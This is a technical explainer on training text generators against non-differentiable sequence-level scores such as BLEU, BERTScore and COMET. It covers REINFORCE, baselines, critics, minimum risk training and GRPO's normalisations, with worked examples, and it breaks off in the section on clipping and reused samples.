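# Training text generators on non-differentiable scores: policy gradients or relaxations

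## Why a score on finished text gives no gradient

A text generator is a model that produces language, such as a translation, a summary, an image caption or an answer to a question. Developers judge these models largely by automatic scores computed on the finished text. The best known is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Many newer scores are neural networks. All of these scores are sequence-level metrics, since each gives one number to a whole text.

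Neural networks are usually trained with gradients. For each of the model's parameters, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, changes when that parameter changes slightly. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) lists differentiability among the properties to look for in a loss function. A metric used only for evaluation does not need to be differentiable, and BLEU is not. Translation systems are therefore usually trained on a different quantity from the one used to judge them.

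Researchers have tried to close this gap for neural generators since about 2015, first with BLEU and similar metrics and later with neural metrics. The problem now extends well beyond translation, because developers tune large language models with reward models, which are networks that grade sampled outputs. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job.

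### Word-by-word generation and teacher forcing

The generators in question build a text from left to right. At each step the network reads the input (say, a German sentence) together with the words produced so far, and computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The entries are often pieces of words, but "word" will do here. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word, sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and beam search keeps several partial texts alive and extends them all. The chosen word joins the context, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole text $y$ given the input $x$ is therefore a product over steps,

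$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the words before position $t$.

Ordinary training takes a reference text $y^*$, normally written by a person, and minimises the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x).$$

The part after the bar is the reference text so far, which the model receives as input at every step, whatever it would have produced itself. This is called teacher forcing. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the model's input at the third step is "the cat", and the penalty is 0.69 if it gave "sat" a probability of 0.5, or 0.11 if it gave 0.9. Every term is a smooth function of the parameters, so the gradient is exact and takes little compute, which is why almost everyone starts with this method.

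But the cross-entropy penalty at the third step depends only on the probability of "sat". Moving ten percentage points of probability from "is" to "volcano" leaves the loss unchanged, although "is" gives a passable sentence and "volcano" gives nonsense. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) argues that incorrect outputs with higher BLEU should be more probable than those with lower BLEU, but that maximum-likelihood training cannot rank them because it never shows the model an incorrect output.

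### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing also trains the model to continue only from reference words. In use, the model continues from its own output, which includes mistakes it was never trained to continue from. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch "exposure bias" and warned that errors would accumulate along the sentence.

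An early remedy, scheduled sampling, feeds the model a mixture of reference words and its own predictions but keeps a word-by-word loss against the reference, so the target word may not fit the words before it. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". The target at the next position is still "walk", so the training step pushes the model to write the word twice.

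Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found a limited loss of quality that did not grow as the preceding text got longer, because the language models tended to return to sensible text after a bad start. Other researchers have since linked the effect to hallucination and to changes of subject domain in translation, according to the literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026).

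Recent papers on distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, tend to treat the problem as serious. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a student model of 4 billion parameters trained only on its teacher's reasoning accumulated errors quickly once it had to continue its own. Reasoning traces tend to be much longer than the passages in the 2019 experiments, which may explain part of the difference. The usual remedy is to train the student on text it generated itself, with corrections from the teacher, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as effective in practice. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, however, the teacher's predictions also drifted when the context came from the student, and the drift grew with length.

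The case for training on a sequence-level metric does not depend on exposure bias. A model that recovered perfectly from its own errors would still have learned from a loss that gives "is" and "volcano" the same weight.

### BLEU, and why it fails on single sentences

BLEU starts from n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The matches are clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the" would have a perfect one-word precision against "the cat sat on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/6. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

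$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big),$$

with $r$ the length of the reference and $c$ that of the candidate. The penalty is there because precision alone favours stopping early. The fragment "the cat sat on" has four perfect precisions, and only the factor $e^{1-6/4} \approx 0.61$ keeps it from a perfect score.

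Now take the candidate "the cat is on the mat", which differs from the reference by one word.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Matches in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | the, cat, on, the, mat | 5/6 |
| 2 | 5 | the cat, on the, the mat | 3/5 |
| 3 | 4 | on the mat | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | none | 0/3 |

BLEU takes a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so a decent translation with no four-word match scores zero, the same as gibberish. This rarely happens when BLEU is used as intended, on a whole test set, because it pools the counts from all the sentences before computing the precisions, and some four-word match nearly always turns up. Training needs a score for each output, and zeros are common when outputs are scored individually.

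Smoothing is the usual fix. One common recipe adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision above $n=1$, which turns the last three precisions into 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4 and the score into about 0.49. Google's engineers defined GLEU instead. It pools all n-grams of length one to four, computes precision (matches over the candidate's n-grams) and recall (matches over the reference's n-grams), and takes the smaller. Here 9 of the 18 n-grams on each side match, so GLEU is 0.5. In their experiments, GLEU correlated well with BLEU over a whole corpus. ROUGE, a family of scores common in summarisation, also counts overlaps but emphasises recall.

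### BERTScore and learned metrics

Every score of this kind handles paraphrase poorly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference, even though the second shares its meaning.

BERTScore compares vectors where BLEU compares words. A pretrained language model such as BERT reads each sentence and turns every token into a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. With all vectors scaled to length one, the inner product of two of them is their cosine similarity. Each token then takes the most similar token in the other sentence as its partner, a greedy matching that lets several tokens share one partner. For a reference with vectors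 $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a candidate with vectors $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the cat example, "is" now receives a score equal to its similarity to the closest word in the reference, instead of counting as a miss.

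Zhang and colleagues checked the score against human judgements from WMT, the annual conference on machine translation. It correlated with those judgements better than BLEU did on most language pairs, but not all. For German into English, the correlation across systems was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English, with only five systems, it was 0.499 against 0.657, but rose to 0.826 when rarer words carried more weight.

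Learned metrics add training on human ratings of translations, which BERT did not have. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict a human rater's score from the source sentence, the candidate and the reference. BLEURT, from the same year, is another learned metric. Gehrmann recounts how researchers first validated it as a metric and then tried it as a reward.

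*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent model that scores translations. The team took Google's open-weights model Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, averaged its token vectors and added a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it first on ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, and then mixed in scores from professional translators, who mark individual errors and count one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Lower is better on the second scale, so anyone using the raw output as a reward has to flip its sign. The team also added artificial examples of bad translation, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the rated data contained too few.

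Quality estimation is the same kind of scoring without the reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes COMET's version as the ordinary model with the reference left out of the input. This is very convenient for training, because the source text doesn't need an existing translation. The loss in accuracy looks small. Juraska and colleagues measured how often their model agreed with human raters on which of two translations was better. In single training runs, the agreement rate for English into German was 55.5% when the model was given the reference and 54.8% when it wasn't. For Japanese into Chinese, the rates were 57.7% and 56.7%.

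A larger model does not always judge translations better. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 quality-estimation model with 550 million parameters, on hard pairs of translations. For English into Chinese, it picked the translation humans preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese into English, it did so in only 59% of cases, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

The evaluation task at WMT (2026) supplies references as an optional input, so one competition now covers scoring both with and without references. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that reference-based metrics still beat large language models at grading single segments, although the language models did well at ranking whole systems. The segment-level result is more relevant here because a training reward grades single outputs.

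### The two breaks in the gradient path

Ordinary backpropagation can train on any of these scores only if a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the score. The parameters determine the word probabilities, the generator uses those probabilities to choose words, and the metric scores the chosen words. The probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, but this smoothness can be lost when the generator chooses a word and, for some metrics, again when the score is computed.

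Suppose that after "the cat" the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.52 and "is" 0.48, and that the rest of the sentence is certain. If a small parameter change shifts these probabilities to 0.53 and 0.47, greedy decoding still produces "sat". The text and its score on every metric stay the same, so the derivative is zero. If a change in the other direction makes "is" more likely than "sat", the output changes and unsmoothed BLEU jumps from 1 to 0. As a function of the parameters, the score is therefore constant between jumps, where its slope is zero, and has no defined slope at the jumps.

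Random sampling does not by itself provide a gradient. For a fixed random draw, the sampled word is also a step function of the model's parameters. Each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, so the same break in the gradient recurs at every position in the text.

BLEU blocks the gradient a second time, after the choice of words. It counts n-grams with an indicator function, which returns one if two words are identical and zero otherwise. That function is undefined for a word that is 52% "sat" and 48% "is". The brevity penalty has a similar problem, because it depends on a length that is a whole number. A developer who makes the word choice differentiable must therefore rewrite BLEU's counting as well.

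BERTScore has only the first break. Once it has the words, it computes the score with network layers, inner products and maxima. A maximum has a kink where the best match changes, but backpropagation still works in practice. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) points out that the score itself is differentiable, but its input comes from an argmax or a sample. The gradient passes back from the score to each word's embedding and stops there, because the embedding is looked up in a table by the word's index, an integer that can't change by a small amount.

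COMET, MetricX and their reference-free versions are, like BERTScore, differentiable networks that take discrete words as input. The exception is a metric that generates its evaluation as text. GemSpanEval, the companion model of Juraska and colleagues, generates a list of errors, and a score computed from that list depends on the metric's own discrete word choices, so the second break returns.

### The shared objective

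Both families of method start from a change of target. They give up on the score of one output and aim at the average score over all the outputs the model might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y)\big] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y),$$

averaged in turn over the training inputs. Here $r(y)$ is the reward, meaning the metric or a combination of metrics, and it may use the source or a reference as well. Google's engineers maximised this quantity, and Ranzato and colleagues minimised its negative.

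$J$ is smooth even when $r$ is not, because each possible text has a fixed reward and only its probability changes with the parameters. In the cat example, let $q$ be the probability of "sat" and $1-q$ that of "is", and use GLEU as the reward. Then $J = q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q$. $J$ now rises with a constant slope of 0.5 instead of in steps, so any increase in the probability of "sat" raises it.

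$J$ averages the score over random samples, whereas a deployed translation system often decodes greedily or with beam search. Raising $J$ will usually raise the score of the text users see, but it is not guaranteed to.

The serious obstacle is the sum, which runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the figures Ranzato and colleagues give as typical, that means between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ terms. Nobody can add them up, so every practical method works with an estimate $\hat{g}$ of the true gradient $\nabla J$. An estimate can be off in two ways:

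$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] - \nabla J, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat{g} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] \big\rVert^2.$$

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average and the true value, and variance measures how widely its estimates scatter around that average. If the true slope is 0.5, an estimator that returns 3 or −2 with equal chance has no bias, but a single estimate is nearly useless and has the wrong sign half the time. An estimator that always returns 0.4 has no variance and a bias of −0.1. Averaging 625 independent estimates from the first estimator reduces its typical error from 2.5 to 0.1, the same as the second's, and averaging more would reduce it further. The second estimator's error stays at 0.1 however many estimates are averaged, because more computation reduces variance but not bias. However, a small bias that leaves the sign correct may do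 little harm in a short training run.

Policy gradients leave the discrete words and the metric unchanged and estimate $\nabla J$ from sampled texts and their scores, so the metric only has to return a number. In their basic form these estimates are unbiased, but Shao, Feng and Chen (2018), in *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation*, attribute unstable training and limited gains to their high variance. Relaxations replace the discrete words, the discrete score or both with a smooth approximation and backpropagate through it. Their gradients usually have much lower variance, but they are gradients of the approximation, so any gap between it and $J$ introduces bias.

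## Policy gradients: learning from scored samples

Policy gradients avoid summing over all possible texts. They rewrite the gradient of the expected reward $J$ as an average over the model's outputs, which a program can estimate from a few samples.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Only the probabilities in $J$ depend on the parameters, so differentiating the sum gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

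This is not yet an average, because the terms carry no probability as a weight. The chain rule supplies one. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the gradient, a program samples a text from the model, scores it and multiplies the score by the gradient of the text's log-probability. The estimate is unbiased. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

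The reward appears in the formula only as a number that multiplies a gradient, so the metric doesn't need to be differentiable. The number can come from BLEU, a neural network or a person. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* notes that the method works even when nobody knows the function behind the scores, as with user ratings.

The log-probability of a text is a sum of one term per word, and ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient. The computation is the same as in teacher forcing, except that the sampled text replaces the reference text and the loss is multiplied by the reward. One training step works as follows.

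1. The program takes a batch of inputs, such as source sentences.
2. For each input it samples one or more complete outputs, drawing every word at random from the model's probabilities. Greedy or beam-search outputs will not do, because the average in the formula runs over random samples.
3. The metric scores each finished output.
4. The program subtracts a baseline from each score. The difference is called the advantage, $A$.
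5. It computes the log-probability of each sampled output and backpropagates through the loss $-A \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, treating $A$ as a constant.
6. The optimiser updates the parameters, and the program discards the samples, because the updated model has a slightly different output distribution.

The value of this loss is a poor guide to progress. Developers watch the average reward instead.

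### A one-word example

Suppose the model must fill the gap in "the cat ___ on the mat" from a vocabulary of three words. It gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "sat" 0.3 and "volcano" 0.1. A learned metric scores the three resulting sentences 0.5, 1.0 and 0, so the expected reward is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.6$.

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each word, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of "sat" raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the other two words. The exact gradient of $J$ with respect to that logit is the word's probability times its reward minus the average reward, $0.3 \times (1.0 - 0.6) = 0.12$.

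REINFORCE estimates this number by drawing one word and multiplying its reward by the derivative of its log-probability. With respect to the logit of "sat", that derivative is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ if the draw is "sat" and $-0.3$ otherwise.

| Word drawn | Probability | Reward | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| sat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
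| volcano | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| *Mean* | | | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| *Variance* | | | 0.146 | 0.013 |

Both columns average to the exact gradient. Without a baseline, though, the estimate has the wrong sign in the 60% of draws that produce "is". Because "is" has a positive reward, the update makes it more likely and "sat" less likely, although "sat" is the better word. Drawing "volcano" produces no update because its reward is zero. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 makes all three draws raise the logit of "sat". Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient would require averaging about 1,000 draws without the baseline and about 90 with it.

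The baseline leaves the mean unchanged because probabilities always sum to one. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

So the baseline $b$ may depend on the input and, in the update for a given word, on the words before it, but not on the word itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the baseline as a penalty or an extra reward, since it changes only the variance.

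The expected reward is a natural choice for $b$, though not always the best one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, restate an older result that the variance is lowest when $b$ is an average of the rewards, with each output weighted by the squared size of its gradient. Outputs with large gradients contribute most to the variance, so the baseline should be closest to their rewards. In the cat example, the formula gives 0.62 for all three logits together, so a baseline of 0.6 brings the variance almost to its minimum.

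### Why longer texts make the estimate noisier

A whole text has one score, and REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every word by it. The estimate is

$$\hat g = (r(y) - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Each $s_t$ averages to zero given the words before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and the expected squared size of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of words $T$. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* to show that if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CT$, where $C$ bounds the average squared size of one word's term.

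The cat example shows the growth if the text has 20 words, each chosen independently with the same probabilities and rewards as before, and the metric returns the average of the 20 word rewards. With the baseline at 0.6, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate for one logit is now five times the true gradient, whereas the two were about equal for a single word. The extra noise comes from the other 19 words. A text can contain "sat" in the third position and still score below 0.6 because of poor words elsewhere, and the update then makes "sat" less likely.

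Wei and colleagues measured the effect in two simulated control tasks, where they could compute a near-exact gradient from about two million trials. They divided the variance by the squared size of the average gradient. As the task grew from 5 to 200 actions, this ratio rose from 13 to 533 for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. Translations and captions are tens of words long, which puts them near the low end of this range, where the ratio is smaller. Reasoning traces can be thousands of words long, and Li and colleagues link sudden collapses in training on them to surges in gradient variance.

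### Choosing a baseline

The baseline that takes the least computation is a running average of past rewards. After each new reward $r$, the program moves the average $v$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it, $v \leftarrow v + \eta(r - v)$. A single average over the whole training set doesn't account for some source sentences being harder than others. If a sentence is so hard that every translation scores about 0.3, well below the average, the update pushes down the probability of all its samples, including the best.

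*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) therefore keeps a separate average reward for each input. It subtracts this average from each new reward before using that reward to update the average, because an updated average would depend on the sampled output and the proof of unbiasedness would no longer hold. The method, which also chooses inputs of medium difficulty, beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model. It needs to revisit the same inputs, so it suits a few thousand problems better than a large translation corpus that the model sees once.

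Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, avoid keeping any history. They decode the same input greedily with the current model and use the score of that output as the baseline:

$$\hat g = \big(r(y) - r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \hat y = \text{greedy output}.$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model produces by greedy decoding. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because the greedy caption does not depend on the sample. This method requires one extra decoding per input.

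Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, a metric that compares the n-grams of a caption with those of several human captions. Their simplest model scored 90.9 after cross-entropy training and 106.3 after self-critical training. The earlier method of Ranzato and colleagues, which used a learned baseline, reached 104.9. Rennie and colleagues also tried recomputing the baseline at every word by completing the partial caption greedily, but this brought no significant further gain, so credit for individual words seems to matter little in texts as short as captions.

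A program that samples several outputs per input already has what it needs for a baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, use the other samples for the same input. With $K$ samples, the baseline for output $y_k$ is the average reward of the rest:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(y_j).$$

The program leaves out $y_k$ itself, so $b_k$ is independent of it and the estimate remains unbiased. This is the leave-one-out baseline.

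The number of samples matters, as the cat example shows. The table gives the variance of the estimate from one sampled word under different baselines.

| Baseline | Variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.146 |
| Reward of one other sample | 0.032 |
| Reward of the greedy word, "is" (0.5) | 0.025 |
| Average reward of four other samples | 0.018 |
| Exact expected reward (0.6) | 0.013 |

A single other sample makes a noisy baseline for the expected reward. The greedy output works better because its score is more stable, though slightly off, and the average of four other samples works better than either. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, found the same order on real captions. With one captioning model, CIDEr was 122.1 with a single sampled caption as the baseline, 122.7 with the greedy caption and 123.9 with the average of four others. The gain over the greedy baseline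 was largest for a Transformer, from 126.6 to 129.6. In a longer training schedule, repeated from five starting models, the gain shrank to 0.6 points but appeared every time. Averaging the other samples also had lower measured gradient variance and ran slightly faster, since it needs no greedy decoding.

### Learned critics

The baselines so far assign one number to a whole text. A critic is a second neural network that instead predicts the final reward from the text up to a given word. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known method that uses a critic, and early pipelines for tuning language models on human preferences relied on it.

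A critic that serves only as a baseline introduces no bias, because its prediction depends only on the words before the current one. Many implementations also substitute the critic's prediction for part of the outcome. They evaluate a word by how much the predicted reward rises after it, instead of waiting for the final score. This practice, called bootstrapping, removes the noise that later words add, but any error in the critic biases the gradient.

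Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. Which method did better depended on how many sampled texts went into each update. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 texts per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 texts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Large batches average out GRPO's noise but do not remove the bias from PPO's critic. The PPO variants that bootstrapped heavily lost their lead first.

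The amount of computation needed in the terminal tasks followed the same pattern. At the small end, PPO matched GRPO with about a quarter of the computation (91 against 342 GPU-hours), but at the large end, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less. The critic in these experiments also saw information hidden from the generator, such as the reference solution, which may have made the critic seem more useful than it would otherwise be.

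For training on a sequence-level metric, the case for a critic is weaker than these figures suggest. Translations are short and take little compute to sample, so a developer can usually generate several per input and use the leave-one-out average. For longer texts, Li and colleagues propose a compromise between a critic and the leave-one-out average. They compute a separate baseline for each word position from the group's rewards, giving more weight to outputs with larger gradients up to that point, and estimate those gradients from the word probabilities alone. With 4 samples per input, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%.

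### Minimum risk training

Some of the most widely used methods are not quite policy gradients, because they change the quantity that training optimises. The oldest in neural translation is minimum risk training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample up to 100 translations of a source sentence, remove duplicates and add the reference. They then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one over this small set $S$:

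$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours probable outputs. Shen and colleagues state the objective as a loss to minimise, the negative of the metric, which comes to the same thing. As in REINFORCE, the metric needs no derivative. Writing $\bar r_Q$ for the average reward under $Q$, the gradient is

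$$\nabla \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_Q\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so the method comes with a built-in baseline.

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) proved that the minimum risk training formula does not approximate the expected reward, although papers often present it that way. In the paper's counterexample, a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probabilities of three outputs to $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and the remainder, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with a sample size of two converges to about 0.295.

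The rescaling causes this. Within $S$, one output can gain weight only if another sampled output loses it, whereas in the real model the probability could come from any text. In the cat example, the true gradient lowers the logits of "is" and "volcano" equally fast. Minimum risk training with two samples and $\alpha = 1$ lowers "is" about 1.8 times as fast as "volcano" on average, because "is" is sampled together with "sat" far more often than "volcano" is.

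The loss of reward in the counterexample is tiny. The expected reward at 0.295 is 0.5605, against a maximum of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues point out that a different parametrisation could place the two solutions arbitrarily far apart, but that distance is between parameter values, not rewards.

The usual settings may also shrink the bias. Choshen and colleagues describe $\alpha = 0.005$ as common. At that value, two outputs whose probabilities differ by a factor of a million receive weights that differ by only 7%. $Q$ is then almost uniform, and the gradient above is nearly proportional to an ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline. This holds only if duplicates are kept and every output is sampled from the model. Removing duplicates gives improbable outputs too much weight, and adding the reference introduces a text the model might never have sampled.

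### GRPO and its normalisations

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, in 2024, and it spread widely after the release of the company's R1 reasoning model in early 2025. For each input, the program samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them and compares each score with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Every word of output $y_i$ shares the advantage $A_i$. The full objective, which training maximises, is

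$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x)},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the samples. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

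The group mean includes the output's own reward, which breaks the rule for baselines, but the effect is small. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, note that the expected gradient is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one. This factor is the same for every input if all groups are the same size, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

They also work out how large a group should be. If a program can afford $N$ sampled outputs per update, larger groups give better baselines but leave fewer distinct inputs. The squared error of the gradient is smallest at

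$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between inputs and $c_3$ measures the noise within an input that a larger group can remove. The best size varied between datasets and over the course of training, so no single number suits every run.

Groups also waste computation when all their outputs score the same, because every advantage is then zero, as Xu and Ding stress. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards and less often with continuous metrics, although unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU can cause it too because it gives many outputs a score of zero.

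#### Dividing by the standard deviation

For a single input, dividing by the standard deviation mostly rescales the gradient. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO recovers the direction of the policy gradient as the group size $G$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The division causes a problem across inputs, because each input has its own standard deviation and so its gradient is rescaled by a different amount.

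In the cat example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, so with a large group, dividing by it turns the gradient of 0.12 into 0.4. A second input has the same word probabilities but rewards of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. The choice of word matters a tenth as much, so the true gradient is 0.012. But the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, at 0.03, and the division again gives a gradient of 0.4. GRPO therefore gives a trivial difference in score the same weight as a large one.

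*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and removes the division in its variant, Dr. GRPO. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, a problem the model solves with probability $p$ has a weight of $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. With the division, a problem the model solves half the time counts about 5 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time, instead of about 25 times as much.

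It is still unclear whether this is a fault. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size suited to the local curvature of the objective. *RAGEN-2* (2026) argues that it amplifies noise, with the minimum error of an input's gradient estimate rising as the variance of its rewards falls. The choice hardly mattered in a small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026). After 80 training steps, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of school mathematics problems with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the length and standard-deviation terms. Such a short run could easily miss a slow drift.

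*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation, but its argument assumes that each question has a single correct answer, which is not true of translation and summarisation. Wei and colleagues warn that this division is riskier with continuous rewards, because the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude. Both are reasons against using it with metrics such as COMET. If the rewards need rescaling, one option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Xu and Ding do, which scales the rewards for all inputs in the batch by the same factor.

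#### Dividing by length

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO's objective looks harmless, since averaging over words is routine in teacher forcing. Here it changes the goal. With a fixed baseline $b$ and fresh samples, a program that divides each output's loss by its length follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(y) - b}{|y|}\right]$$

instead of $J$, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation. An output that scores above the baseline raises this quantity more if it is short. One that scores below it does less harm if it is long: the penalty per word on a bad output of 100 words is a tenth of that on an equally bad output of 10.

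When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Without the two divisions, length levelled off and incorrect answers became much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same explanation and found that training on incorrect responses contributed significantly to the growth. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in all five popular open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

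Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, fixes this. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's corrections increase gradient variance. The length drift is probably weaker in translation than in reasoning, because the source text limits how long a sensible translation can be, but a developer still has little reason to keep the original factor.

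#### Clipping and reused samples

Generating text often takes more GPU time than any other part of training. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, it took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. Developers therefore like to make several updates from one set of samples, although after the first update the model that generated them, $p_{\text{old}}$, is out of date.

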